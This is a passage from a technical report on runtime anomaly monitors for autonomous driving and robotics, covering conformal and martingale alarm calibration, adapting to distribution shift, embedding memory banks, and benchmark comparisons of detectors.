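Cai and Koutsoukos built two alarms of this kind for their emergency brake, both with a fixed calibration set of 2,040 images. The first uses a variational autoencoder. For each camera image it generates several reconstructions, such as ten, computes a p-value from the error of each, and combines these p-values in a mixture martingale M. A version of CUSUM then adds up the evidence over time:

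Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln Mₜ₋₁ − δ).

The constant δ keeps S near zero during normal operation. In one configuration δ was 6 and the alarm threshold was 156. If ln M rose to 40, S would grow by 34 per frame and cross the threshold on the fifth frame.

The second detector uses Deep SVDD, which produces only one score per image. The detector combines the p-values of the last few frames (again ten, for example) in a sliding window. As each new frame arrives, the oldest one drops out, so losses from a long period of normal driving can't build up. Ville's inequality covers one game with one start, so it does not limit how often a sliding window raises a false alarm over a whole drive.

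Both detectors compute the p-value as the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new score, without the finite-sample correction. The p-value is therefore zero when the new score exceeds all 2,040 calibration scores. Since 0^(ε−1) is infinite for ε < 1, a single such frame makes the martingale infinite and triggers the alarm at any threshold. Under exchangeability, a normal frame has a 1/2,041 probability of causing this. At 20 frames a second, this happens once every 102 seconds on average.

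With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,041, so a single p-value can multiply the capital by at most 22.6 when ε = 0.5. A bounded bet would also solve the problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5) with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1, so no single p-value can multiply the capital by more than 1.5.

Cai and Koutsoukos chose their alarm thresholds by searching for settings that gave an average detection delay below 25 frames in simulated runs, some of which contained anomalies. They did not derive the thresholds from Ville's inequality, so the few false alarms they report are a measured result for those runs, with no theoretical bound.

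### Correlated frames and repeated reconstructions

The reconstructions of an image are exchangeable with one another, because the autoencoder draws them in the same way from the same image. Cai and Koutsoukos conclude from this that their p-values are independent and uniform. But each p-value compares a reconstruction's score with calibration scores from other images, so the reconstructions' scores would also have to be exchangeable with the calibration scores.

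Suppose that a normal image is slightly hard to rebuild, with an error at the 95th percentile of the calibration errors, and that its ten reconstructions differ little. All ten p-values are then about 0.05, and the power martingale with ε = 0.5 reaches

(0.5/√0.05)¹⁰ = 3,125.

About one normal image in 20 would reach this value, or one every second, whereas the probability would be at most 1 in 3,125 if the p-values were independent. Drawing more reconstructions makes this worse because it multiplies the same evidence by itself. Cai and Koutsoukos observed a mild case of this problem in their simulation, when a speed limit sign that the network reconstructed poorly raised the martingale during a normal run.

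They are more cautious about the sliding window, conceding that successive camera inputs are correlated in time and "therefore not independent", and that the p-values are not guaranteed to be independent and uniform. They argue that the frames in a short window can still be treated as exchangeable if the camera captures them much faster than the scene changes, so that successive frames differ mainly by random noise. This argument has the same problem as the reconstructions. Ten nearly identical frames of one road sign are exchangeable with each other, but they amount to roughly one observation when compared with a calibration set drawn from many scenes.

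Correlation harms a threshold on single frames much less. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) extends the conformal guarantee, with a small penalty, to stationary processes whose distant values are nearly independent. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, obtain a sharper penalty. They measure dependence with a "switch coefficient", which compares the distribution of the series, after a stretch is deleted, with its distribution when the blocks on either side of the gap are swapped. For a process with a memory of t steps and n calibration points, the penalty is roughly proportional to t/n, compared with √(t/n) in an earlier bound. With a memory of 100 frames and 10,000 calibration frames, these ratios are 1% and 10%.

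This explains why ordinary calibration often works on time series. A recording much longer than the memory of the process contains a representative sample of its states, even though neighbouring frames are alike. But the result applies only to the probability of an error at one point in time. Successive p-values may still be dependent, so the result does not justify multiplying them.

### One test per run

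Recent work in robotics avoids the problem by treating a whole run as one observation. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitor a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They smooth the anomaly scores within each nominal run, keep each run's highest smoothed score, and set the threshold at a quantile of these maxima.

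A normal run contains a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so one comparison covers every frame. If an engineer sets the threshold to the highest score from 19 normal runs, a new normal run has at most a 1/20 chance of exceeding it, by the same ranking argument as before. This holds however the frames within a run are correlated, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

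A constant threshold has to be high enough for the point in a run where normal scores peak. Suppose the average score of normal runs rises from 1 at the start to 5 when the robot grips the cable, and normal runs rarely exceed the average by more than 1. A constant threshold must then be about 6, so it would miss a jump to 3 at the start. A time-varying band would catch the jump, because its threshold rises with the average, from 2 to 6.

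Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, construct such a band for robots that learn from human demonstrations:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. Compute the average score μ(t) at each time t from the first group.
3. For each run in the second group, find its largest deviation from μ(t) over the whole run, scaled by a chosen function s(t).
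4. Take a high quantile k of these deviations and set the threshold at μ(t) + k·s(t).

Because step 3 uses the largest deviation in a run, the bound again covers the whole run. A simpler method takes a separate quantile at each time step, but this controls the false alarm rate only at that step. In the paper's tests, the simpler method had the best combined score for accuracy and speed, but it accepted only 65% of successful runs, compared with 84% for the band.

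The monitor by Römer and colleagues raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also uncertain. Requiring both conditions can only remove alarms, so either condition's bound on the false alarm rate also holds for the combined monitor. The proof assumes that successful runs are independent and identically distributed, and it doesn't guarantee that failures will be detected. It also requires separate runs for training and calibration, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both. This can set the threshold too low, because a network usually gives lower scores to its training data. With only ten calibration runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11.

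A false alarm rate per run still has to be converted into a rate per hour. A robot that repeats a seven-second task without a break completes about 514 runs an hour, so a 5% false alarm rate per run allows about 26 false alarms an hour. Driving is harder to divide into comparable runs, because a motorway trip and a drive through a town differ in length and difficulty. A threshold calibrated on one gives little indication of the false alarm rate on the other.

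### When conditions shift

Calibrating on whole runs removes the need for exchangeable frames, but new runs must still be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the environment, the operator's behaviour, worn hardware or drifting sensors break this condition, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. Suppose the maximum scores of normal runs follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. If an ageing camera raises all scores by one standard deviation of that distribution, the false alarm rate rises to 26%.

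New tasks have the same effect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a time-varying band to monitor robots on tasks absent from the calibration data, and notes that the false alarm guarantee requires calibration and test runs to be exchangeable.

A monitor should raise an alarm when there is a sudden fault. But if a fleet operator has accepted a change as harmless, such as a new season or a slightly different camera, the operator needs a monitor that adjusts to it.

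#### Weighting recent scores

One way to adjust is to give some calibration scores more weight than others. With weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, the p-value becomes

p = (1 + Σ wᵢ over scores sᵢ ≥ s) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply this to the errors of a pretrained forecasting model. Their program learns the weights from past data by making the resulting p-values as close to uniform as possible. The false alarm rate is then at most

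α + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if the new score trades places with score i. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero. If 99 scores have weight 1 and each dᵢ is 0.1, a target of 1% turns into a bound of almost 11%.

The operator does not know the dᵢ, so this formula shows how weighting can help but cannot be used to calculate a number for a safety case. Barber and Pananjady add that the penalty can be large for a time series even when its distribution never changes, because the latest value no longer resembles its neighbours when it is moved to an earlier position.

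Adaptation can also hide an anomaly. If the weights shrink by 1% with each frame into the past, they add up to about 100, so the monitor has an effective memory of about 100 frames, or five seconds at 20 frames a second. Fog that thickens over a minute could then raise the reference scores along with the new ones and never produce a small p-value. Martinez Gil and colleagues ask that the past data ideally be free of anomalies, but a monitor that updates itself on the road cannot independently check this.

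#### Separating harmless from harmful shifts

*SPACE* (2026), a forecasting method, assumes exchangeability only within the current regime, meaning the period since the last change in conditions. A driving monitor could treat a tunnel and the open road after it as separate regimes, but it would first have to detect the boundary and would have few reference scores just after crossing it.

WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, also tries to decide which changes deserve an alarm. It runs two martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, the second starts reweighting its calibration data to match the new inputs. The second martingale stays low if the shift is mild and the relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged. It raises an alarm if that relation has changed or if the new inputs lie too far outside the calibration data. An early version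 of the paper omitted an assumption that the theory needs. The authors have since corrected this and report that the experimental results are unaffected.

The second martingale scores each prediction against the correct answer, so it needs that answer soon after the prediction. The simulated brake's monitor does not get it. On a real vehicle, a lidar might supply the true distance a moment later, but the alarm would then also depend on the lidar working in the same rain.

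## What each method must store and compare with during operation

Every method described so far must store its network's weights and a list of calibration scores. For the simulated brake, the 2,040 scores take up about 8 kB at four bytes each. Cai and Koutsoukos sort them before the drive, so finding a p-value takes only a quick search. What else a method needs depends on how it computes its score.

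An autoencoder needs only its trained network, because it compares each input with the network's reconstruction of it. Deep SVDD also needs its centre, a list of 1,568 numbers in the brake's monitor. A fitted Gaussian needs a mean and a covariance matrix, or d + d² numbers for d features, regardless of how many nominal frames were used to fit it. A nearest-example score such as CSI's needs a bank of stored embeddings of nominal data, which grows with every hour of recording.

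CSI's embeddings have 128 numbers, and the bank holds one for each of four rotations of a frame. For ten million nominal frames, or about 139 hours at 20 frames a second, it takes up

10,000,000 × 4 × 128 × 4 bytes ≈ 20.5 GB.

The table compares the methods for these ten million frames, assuming 128 features for the Gaussian. It leaves out weights and calibration scores.

| Method | Extra storage | Work per frame | Recent frames needed |
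|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, ten reconstructions | None | 1 encoder pass, 10 decoder passes | None, only a running sum |
| Deep SVDD | 6 kB | 1 encoder pass | p-values of the last ten or so |
| Fitted Gaussian | 66 kB | 1 encoder pass, about 16,500 multiplications | Same as Deep SVDD |
| CSI, full bank | 20.5 GB | 40 encoder passes, 51 billion multiplications | Same as Deep SVDD |
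| CSI, 1% of the bank | 205 MB | 40 encoder passes, 0.5 billion multiplications | Same as Deep SVDD |

The last column depends more on the alarm rule than on the score. A monitor that evaluates each frame separately needs no recent frames, while one that combines evidence over time must store some p-values, which take up only a few bytes.

Cai and Koutsoukos rejected nearest-neighbour scores because they considered it infeasible to store the training data in a real system. Their objection is reasonable for the full 20.5 GB bank. Without a search index, the monitor would have to read the whole bank for every frame, or 410 GB a second. A 205 MB bank would need far less storage and reduce the reading to 4.1 GB a second.

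### Shrinking the bank

To shrink the bank, Tack and colleagues clustered the embeddings for each rotation by cosine similarity and kept only the cluster centres. They then repeated their one-class tests with the smaller banks.

| Share of bank kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9422 | 0.8927 | 0.9106 |
| 10% | 0.9430 | 0.8946 | 0.9151 |
| 100% | 0.9431 | 0.8955 | 0.9163 |

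A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 50 centres per rotation were enough to represent all horses or all ships. Driving data are less uniform. With 100,000 centres for ten million frames, each centre represents 100 frames on average, or five seconds of driving. A short tunnel that the fleet drove through once may not get its own centre. The monitor could then raise an alarm in every similar tunnel, which would barely change the average AUROC.

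PatchCore, a detector for industrial inspection, instead chooses the entries in its bank to minimise the largest distance from any training example to its nearest stored entry. This rule favours rare scenes, but it would also keep images taken through a smeared lens if they were accidentally included in the nominal recordings, because they too lie far from everything else.

The number of encoder passes matters more for CSI's accuracy than the size of the bank. The evaluation command in Tack and colleagues' published code averages the score over ten random views of an image. Each view needs four rotations, so an image takes 40 passes, or 800 a second for a camera at 20 frames a second. Cutting the passes from 40 to four lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.9413 to 0.9222, about 20 times the drop from cutting the bank by 99%. Keeping the random crops at a fixed size raised the 40-pass AUROC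 to 0.9431.

### How many calibration scores a threshold needs

The smallest p-value that n calibration scores can produce is 1/(n + 1), for an input that scores above all of them. A monitor that raises an alarm when p ≤ ε can do so only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε, so it needs

n ≥ 1/ε − 1.

The detector can never raise an alarm if it stores too few scores from nominal driving. A threshold ε of 5% needs at least 19 scores, and a threshold of 1% needs at least 99. For one expected false alarm an hour at 20 frames a second, ε is 1/72,000, which requires 71,999 scores, one frame short of an hour of driving. These scores take up only 288 kB, so the difficulty is collecting them.

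With the brake's 2,040 scores, a monitor that judges single frames would raise at least 35 false alarms an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also monitored a self-driving controller for lines an attacker painted on the road. With 127 calibration images and ten frames a second, the lowest possible rate for that monitor would be 281 false alarms an hour. Combining evidence from several frames avoids this limit.

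The minimum is also unreliable because the threshold then depends on the single highest calibration score. Even if frames were independent, about one calibration set in 20 would give more than three expected false alarms an hour instead of one. With ten hours of calibration data, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate falls from about 100% of its mean to 32%. Because neighbouring frames are correlated, the engineer needs even more hours than this calculation implies.

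### Banks of pretrained embeddings

A designer can also fill a bank without training a network. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used pretrained models in two ways. In one, an object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a language model turns the list into an embedding. In the other, CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, embeds the image directly. The simplest score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding, but most of their tests used the five best matches. If the score exceeds the threshold, a slower language model determines whether the anomaly requires a change of plan. Comparison with the bank took negligible time relative to running the embedding model.

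The threshold is a quantile of the stored embeddings' own scores, such as the 95th percentile. Each embedding must be scored against the rest of the bank, because it would match itself perfectly. For video, leaving out only the frame itself is not enough, since the next frame is almost a copy. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, therefore leave out every frame from the same run.

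The bank's coverage matters more than its size. Sinha and colleagues wrote scene descriptions for a warehouse robot, a robot taxi and an air taxi, and varied what the bank contained. Accuracy grew logarithmically with the number of stored scenes, but linearly with the share of normal concepts (such as "icy helipad") that appeared in at least one of them. An hour of driving on a new kind of road should therefore improve accuracy more than ten further hours on a familiar one.

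In a CARLA simulator test by Sinha and colleagues, the monitor's false alarm rate depended heavily on which routes the bank covered. With CLIP embeddings and a bank that contained normal images from the same routes as the anomalies, the monitor detected 86% of anomalous observations and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. When the bank contained only images from other routes, the monitor flagged 57% of normal observations. Detection rose to 99%, mainly because so much now looked unfamiliar. The second result is more relevant to a vehicle entering a new street. Embeddings of object lists are less sensitive to a street's appearance, and those from the language model Mistral reached 95% detection at 5% false alarms. That result assumes a perfect object detector, since the lists came from the simulator.

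Ronecker and colleagues store embeddings of small image patches so that the monitor can also show where an anomaly is. The vision network DINOv2 produces 256 patch embeddings of 384 numbers each per image. These take up 393 kB, 192 times as much as CSI stores per frame, so ten million frames would take up 3.9 TB. A second version averages the embeddings of patches that belong to the same object and stores only one embedding per object.

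| Monitor | Anomalous frames detected | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 36% | 49% |
| Patches, small detections removed | 36% | 36% |
| Objects | 37% | 27% |
| Objects, small detections removed | 44% | 17% |

Many of the false alarms came from vegetation and unusual buildings, which Ronecker and colleagues attribute partly to their small bank. A larger bank would not help detect a stop sign printed on a billboard, because only the combination is unusual, and the sign and the billboard each closely match normal examples in the bank. The patch version detected 4% of these cases and the best object version 17%.

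The bank may also be unnecessary. In the text tests by Sinha and colleagues, a Mahalanobis distance, which needs only a mean and covariance, did about as well as comparing with the nearest examples. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) combined four pretrained vision models with five ways of modelling the density of their features. These combinations detected unfamiliar driving inputs better than established methods did. The method in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) stores no nominal data. Its vision-language model infers what a driver should do in a scene and compares this with the car's actual motion. This addresses the billboard problem directly, but it takes a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor,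 which is too slow to warn a moving car.

### When the references go stale

A bank recorded in summer contains no snow, but the operator can add winter recordings without changing the network, which is an advantage over an autoencoder or Deep SVDD. However, a new encoder makes every stored embedding useless. The operator must then recompute the bank from the original images, so someone must keep those images, though not necessarily on the vehicle.

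New entries also affect the calibration. An extra embedding can only raise an input's highest similarity, which makes the input look more normal. If the engineer keeps the calibration scores computed with the smaller bank, new p-values will tend to be too large. False alarms stay within their limit, but the monitor misses more anomalies. Recomputing the scores requires the calibration embeddings, which take 147 MB for 71,999 frames and four rotations.

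Letting the monitor extend its own bank can hide a gradual anomaly, just as weighting recent scores can. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the bank covers 0 to 1. The monitor accepts any frame within 0.1 of a stored one and adds it to the bank. Dirt then builds up on the lens and raises the embedding from 1 by 0.001 per frame. With a fixed bank, the monitor would raise an alarm after about 100 frames, or five seconds. If it keeps adding frames to the bank, it never raises one, because each frame is only 0.001 from the one before.

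Abrupt anomalies can also enter the bank if someone wrongly approves them. Once it contains one image of a fallen ladder, a detector that uses the highest similarity as its score will accept every similar ladder. Using the five best matches gives little protection, because a camera captures five images of the same ladder in a quarter of a second. Those few images would barely change a Gaussian fitted to ten million frames. But an operator who discovers the mistake can delete the ladder from the bank, whereas removing it from a network's weights requires retraining.

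Waiting before using new patterns as references reduces the risk but causes false alarms. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a time-series detector that must observe a new normal pattern for a while before using it as a reference. Until then, the detector scores the pattern as anomalous. A short delay before reporting removes some of these false alarms, but on a road it would add to the detection delay.

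### Corrections by a human reviewer

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tested updates that a person approves. The tests used PatchCore on MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. PatchCore stores features of image patches in a memory bank and scores an image by the patch that lies farthest from the bank. Whenever it flagged a normal image, a simulated reviewer marked the image as normal, and the program added the image's 784 patches to the bank. In a second version, the program added only patches that lay farther from the bank than the median normal patch.

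The table gives the AUROC for five of the 15 categories, measured on images that were never added to the bank. The test must exclude stored images because each would match an exact copy of itself.

| Category | Before | All patches added | Only novel patches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.972 | 0.927 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Transistor | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.967 |
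| Pill | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| Grid | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.835 |

Corrections helped most where the original bank covered normal appearance poorly, as with toothbrushes, which had only 60 training images. Where coverage was already good, adding everything did harm. New entries lower the scores of both defects and normal images, and the AUROC drops if the defects' scores fall more. The novelty rule prevented this drop in every category except grid.

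When the bank was built from only ten images, corrections significantly improved results in 12 categories and harmed none, closing a median of 66% of the gap to a bank built from the full training set. This is encouraging for a vehicle that moves to a new region, although products photographed in a fixed position vary far less than streets. The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes, and Abbas and colleagues warn that wrong labels do the most damage in small banks. More important for safety, the corrections fixed false alarms but not missed anomalies, because deleting the bank entries nearest to a missed defect changed almost nothing.

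A language model might do some of the reviewing. In a drone test by Sinha and colleagues, a keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, and the slower language model correctly classified it as harmless. Adding the keyboard to the bank would prevent a second alarm, but Sinha and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Deciding when to update

Autoencoders can also adapt, but then they must store more than weights and calibration scores. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) keeps a reference window and a moving window of recent data. It compares the losses in the two windows with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than the other. If the losses differ enough, the program briefly trains the network further.

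Such tests can be unreliable triggers. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), several drift detectors raised alerts on multiple days although nothing had changed. With fewer than 200 samples per batch, PSI, a common measure, did so on nearly all of 30 days. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the false alerts but made the detectors less sensitive to real drift.

Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, require three drift tests to agree and leave the decision to retrain to an operator. Their system monitors the processor and memory use of seven backend services for automated valet parking. For each service, a network chooses among seven anomaly detectors. The network was first trained on labelled, artificially injected anomalies, so the system is not unsupervised in this report's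 sense. A real software update reduced the system's F1 score from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining raised the score to 0.65 on the new data and left it at 0.69 on the old data.

The program mixes past examples into the retraining to preserve performance on the old data. It can store two million examples, which take about 2 GB at four bytes per number. During retraining, it treats every alarm as false unless an operator has confirmed it. Weiß and colleagues chose this default to spare operators from excessive alarms. In a vehicle's safety monitor, the same default would train the monitor to ignore real anomalies whose alarms nobody had time to review.

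## Comparisons on image benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare anomaly detectors on still images with a fixed set of anomalies. The best-known test is one-class CIFAR-10, which treats each of the ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalous. For example, a detector might train on the 5,000 horse images in the training set, then score all 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show horses. Papers usually report the mean of the ten AUROCs.

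### Ten classes, one at a time

Tack and colleagues compared CSI with earlier detectors. They took the first four results below from other papers and produced the last three themselves. Rotation prediction and GOAD both train a network to recognise how an image has been transformed.

| Method | Network | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | None | 0.588 |
| Deep SVDD | LeNet | 0.648 |
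| Rotation prediction | WRN-16-4 | 0.833 |
| GOAD | WRN-10-4 | 0.882 |
| GOAD | ResNet-18 | 0.851 |
| Rotation prediction | ResNet-18 | 0.884 |
| CSI | ResNet-18 | 0.943 |

Deep SVDD and CSI used different networks as well as different scoring methods, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to scoring alone. Deep SVDD used LeNet, which is much smaller than CSI's ResNet-18. The network alone can change a ranking, as when GOAD beat rotation prediction with each method on its original network but lost to it when both used ResNet-18.

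The training augmentations matter even more. Without random cropping, plain SimCLR fell from 0.879 to 0.557, below both of the older methods in the table. The table has no result for Deep SVDD with a ResNet-18 and the same cropping, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the one-class loss.

Detectors built on pretrained networks have since come close to a perfect score on this benchmark. The three highest results on the Papers With Code 2 leaderboard *Anomaly Detection on One-class CIFAR-10* are 0.996, 0.993 and 0.991. The first, from 2022, comes from adapting CLIP by outlier exposure, which uses other photographs as stand-in anomalies during training, so the method is not unsupervised in this report's sense. The second comes from *GeneralAD* (2024), which uses DINOv2 features. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025)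 reports 0.979 on a version of the test in which several CIFAR-10 classes are treated as normal together.

These results also measure something different from the older ones, because a network pretrained on a huge collection of photographs has almost certainly processed many dogs and trucks. The anomalies are therefore absent from the detector's nominal data but not from its pretraining data. A vehicle may meet objects that are rare in both. *GeneralAD* also includes tests on photographs of aircraft and cars, where normal and anomalous images look much more alike.

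### Cats against dogs

CSI's 0.943 is the mean over 90 pairs of one normal and one anomalous class, seven of which fall below 0.80. The table shows the four lowest pairs, along with the result for each when the two classes swap roles.

| Normal class | Anomalous class | AUROC | AUROC with roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 0.670 | 0.903 |
| Deer | Horse | 0.690 | 0.942 |
| Truck | Car | 0.723 | 0.950 |
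| Plane | Car | 0.741 | 0.993 |

A detector trained on cats therefore ranks a dog as more normal than a cat in about a third of comparisons. This has little effect on the mean, which would rise by only 0.33/90, from 0.943 to 0.947, if the detector separated dogs from cats perfectly and nothing else changed. The last column also shows that two classes can be separated well when the detector is trained on one of them but poorly when it is trained on the other.

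Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing the Test* that the reverse protocol, with nine normal classes and one anomalous class, can be ill-posed, even though it looks more relevant to driving, where nominal data contain many kinds of scene and object. They applied three standard scoring rules to raw pixels and to the codes of a variational autoencoder. One rule measures a point's distance from nearby normal points, another measures its density relative to theirs, and the third measures how easily random splits isolate it. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of cases with pixels and in 50% with the codes.

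They attribute this to overlap. If photographs of the held-out class lie in the middle of the normal ones, they score as more normal than unusual photographs of the normal classes. Reversing the score would help with that class but worsen results for classes that the detector already ranks correctly, and an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. A stronger detector might bring every class above 0.5, but Ascárate and colleagues argue that it could do so by exploiting quirks of the dataset, without learning to recognize anomalies in general.

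One proposal is to check how much the classes overlap before trusting an image benchmark. The overlap is measured by "leakage", the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that belong to another class, averaged over all images. With ten equally common classes, features unrelated to class would give a leakage of about 0.9. CIFAR-10 has a leakage of 0.76 in pixels and 0.79 in the autoencoder's codes. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, has 0.24 in pixels and 0.23 in codes.

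The leakage measure separates the difficult datasets from the easy one, but it is less reliable within a dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels, yet they produced an AUROC below 0.5 in 23% of cases, compared with 3% for the pixels. The tests also left out large pretrained networks. Reiss and Hoshen's adapted ImageNet features did well with nine normal classes, so the problem is the combination of classes and features, and CIFAR-10 itself is still usable.

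### Driving images: the score and the features

A benchmark from April 2026 tests nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. The families are reconstruction, density estimation, distance in feature space, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. A program created the anomalies by altering normal images with three types of weather change and four types of adversarial attack (pixel changes computed to mislead a network). The benchmark compares the detectors on AUROC and area under the precision-recall curve, F1 at five thresholds, and computing time.

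Distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently across datasets and alterations, with density estimation close behind. Reconstruction methods and GANs varied more and became less reliable under attacks and complex alterations. The result for reconstruction agrees with tests by Yamaç and colleagues, in which an ordinary autoencoder rebuilt blurred photographs almost as well as sharp ones. However, distance-based detectors depend on the quality of the features they use, and the results of a second benchmark are a reason not to treat this one as a general ranking of method families.

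In that benchmark, Keser and colleagues modelled the features of Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, and used held-out Cityscapes images as the normal test images. One set of anomalies, Lost and Found, contains photographs of real road hazards, and another contains Cityscapes images with objects added by a generative model. The table compares two pretrained networks, CLIP and the text-prompted object detector Grounding DINO. The percentage in brackets is the share of anomalous images missed when the threshold flags 5% of normal ones.

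| Features | Score | Lost and Found | Painted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Average similarity | 0.94 (24%) | 0.93 (54%) |
| CLIP | Gaussian mixture | 0.94 (23%) | 0.94 (53%) |
| CLIP | Normalizing flow | 0.88 (37%) | 0.94 (43%) |
| Grounding DINO | Average similarity | 0.88 (47%) | 0.60 (83%) |
| Grounding DINO | Gaussian mixture | 0.91 (32%) | 0.76 (58%) |
| Grounding DINO | Normalizing flow | 0.95 (16%) | 0.99 (2%) |

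Which network is better depends on the score. With average similarity to the nominal data, CLIP performs much better on painted objects, while with a normalizing flow Grounding DINO performs better. The table also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold. CLIP with a Gaussian mixture has an AUROC of 0.94 on both sets of anomalies, but misses 23% of one and 53% of the other.

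Keser and colleagues also tested seven established detectors that use the outputs, features or gradients of a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road or car. One of the seven, which scores an image by its distance to the nearest training features, did badly, reaching 0.68 on Lost and Found, 0.49 on painted objects, 0.57 in dense artificial fog and 0.42 in artificial rain. Another, GradNorm, which uses gradients, would have ranked near the top on weather alone, with 0.98 in the fog and 0.99 in the rain, but it reached only 0.45 on painted objects.

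Broader pretraining helped in some tests and hurt in others. With a ResNet-50 and a Gaussian mixture, replacing ImageNet features with those of a vision foundation model (a network pretrained on broad data for many tasks) raised the AUROC on Lost and Found from 0.76 to 0.90. It lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.85 in dense artificial fog and from 0.94 to 0.85 in artificial rain.

### How the test images are made

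The best combination, Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow, missed none of the images with artificial rain at the same 5% threshold, but it missed 35% of the photographs of real rain from the ACDC dataset. Keser and colleagues explain that the artificial rain consists of effects on the lens, whereas ACDC shows rain in the environment. The same detector missed 8% of images in real fog, 4% in snow and 2% at night. It missed 36% of images with thin artificial fog and none with dense artificial fog, so a tester can also make the detector look better by choosing thicker fog.

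The images of real anomalies come from ACDC and Lost and Found, which were recorded separately from the normal test images in Cityscapes. A detector can therefore score higher by responding to a different camera or different streets rather than to the anomalies. Testing it on clear-weather images from the anomaly recordings, labelled as normal, would show how large this effect is.

Artificial anomalies avoid a change of camera, but the program that makes them may leave traces. Tack and colleagues found that incorrect resizing had left noise in two popular sets of foreign images used to test networks trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each image by how far its roughness, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, lay from the training average. This score used no neural network, yet on one of the sets, LSUN, it reached an AUROC of 0.957, ahead of all three earlier methods in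 their comparison. With correctly resized images, its AUROC fell to 0.441 and CSI's fell from 0.975 to 0.903.

It is not known whether the painted objects in the driving test contain similar traces, but the higher score on those objects (0.99) than on real hazards (0.95) is a reason to check. Zhang, Yang and colleagues list inconsistent datasets and faulty evaluation practices among the main obstacles to tracking progress in OOD detection for images.

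*AnoVox* introduces a dataset made in the CARLA simulator, which can put unusual objects into a scene without editing a photograph. The dataset includes data from several kinds of sensors and an explicit definition of normality. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) chose it because they found fault with the alternatives. One treats motorcycles, bicycles and trains as anomalies. Two others contain only anomalous images, so they can't be used to measure false alarms on normal images.

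### Eight detectors on AnoVox

Genilotti and colleagues used 1,850 camera frames from ten simulated road scenes. About 14.8% of the frames (roughly 274) contain an anomalous object at a critical point on the road. They trained eight detectors, most developed for industrial inspection, on normal frames only, and tested them with up to four backbones, the pretrained networks that supply the features. WideResNet and DeiT-Small are the larger backbones, and MobileNet and DeiT-Tiny are the smaller ones.

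The first four numeric columns give the image-level AUROC. The last column gives each detector's best pixel-level average precision, which is high when the anomaly map marks the object and little else.

| Detector and basis of its score | WideResNet | MobileNet | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Tiny | Best pixel precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, stored patches | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
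| PaDiM, a Gaussian for each image position | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| FastFlow, normalizing flow | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Dinomaly, rebuilt features | – | – | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| RD4AD, rebuilt features | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| STFPM, one network imitating another | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| CFA, stored patches in hyperspheres | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
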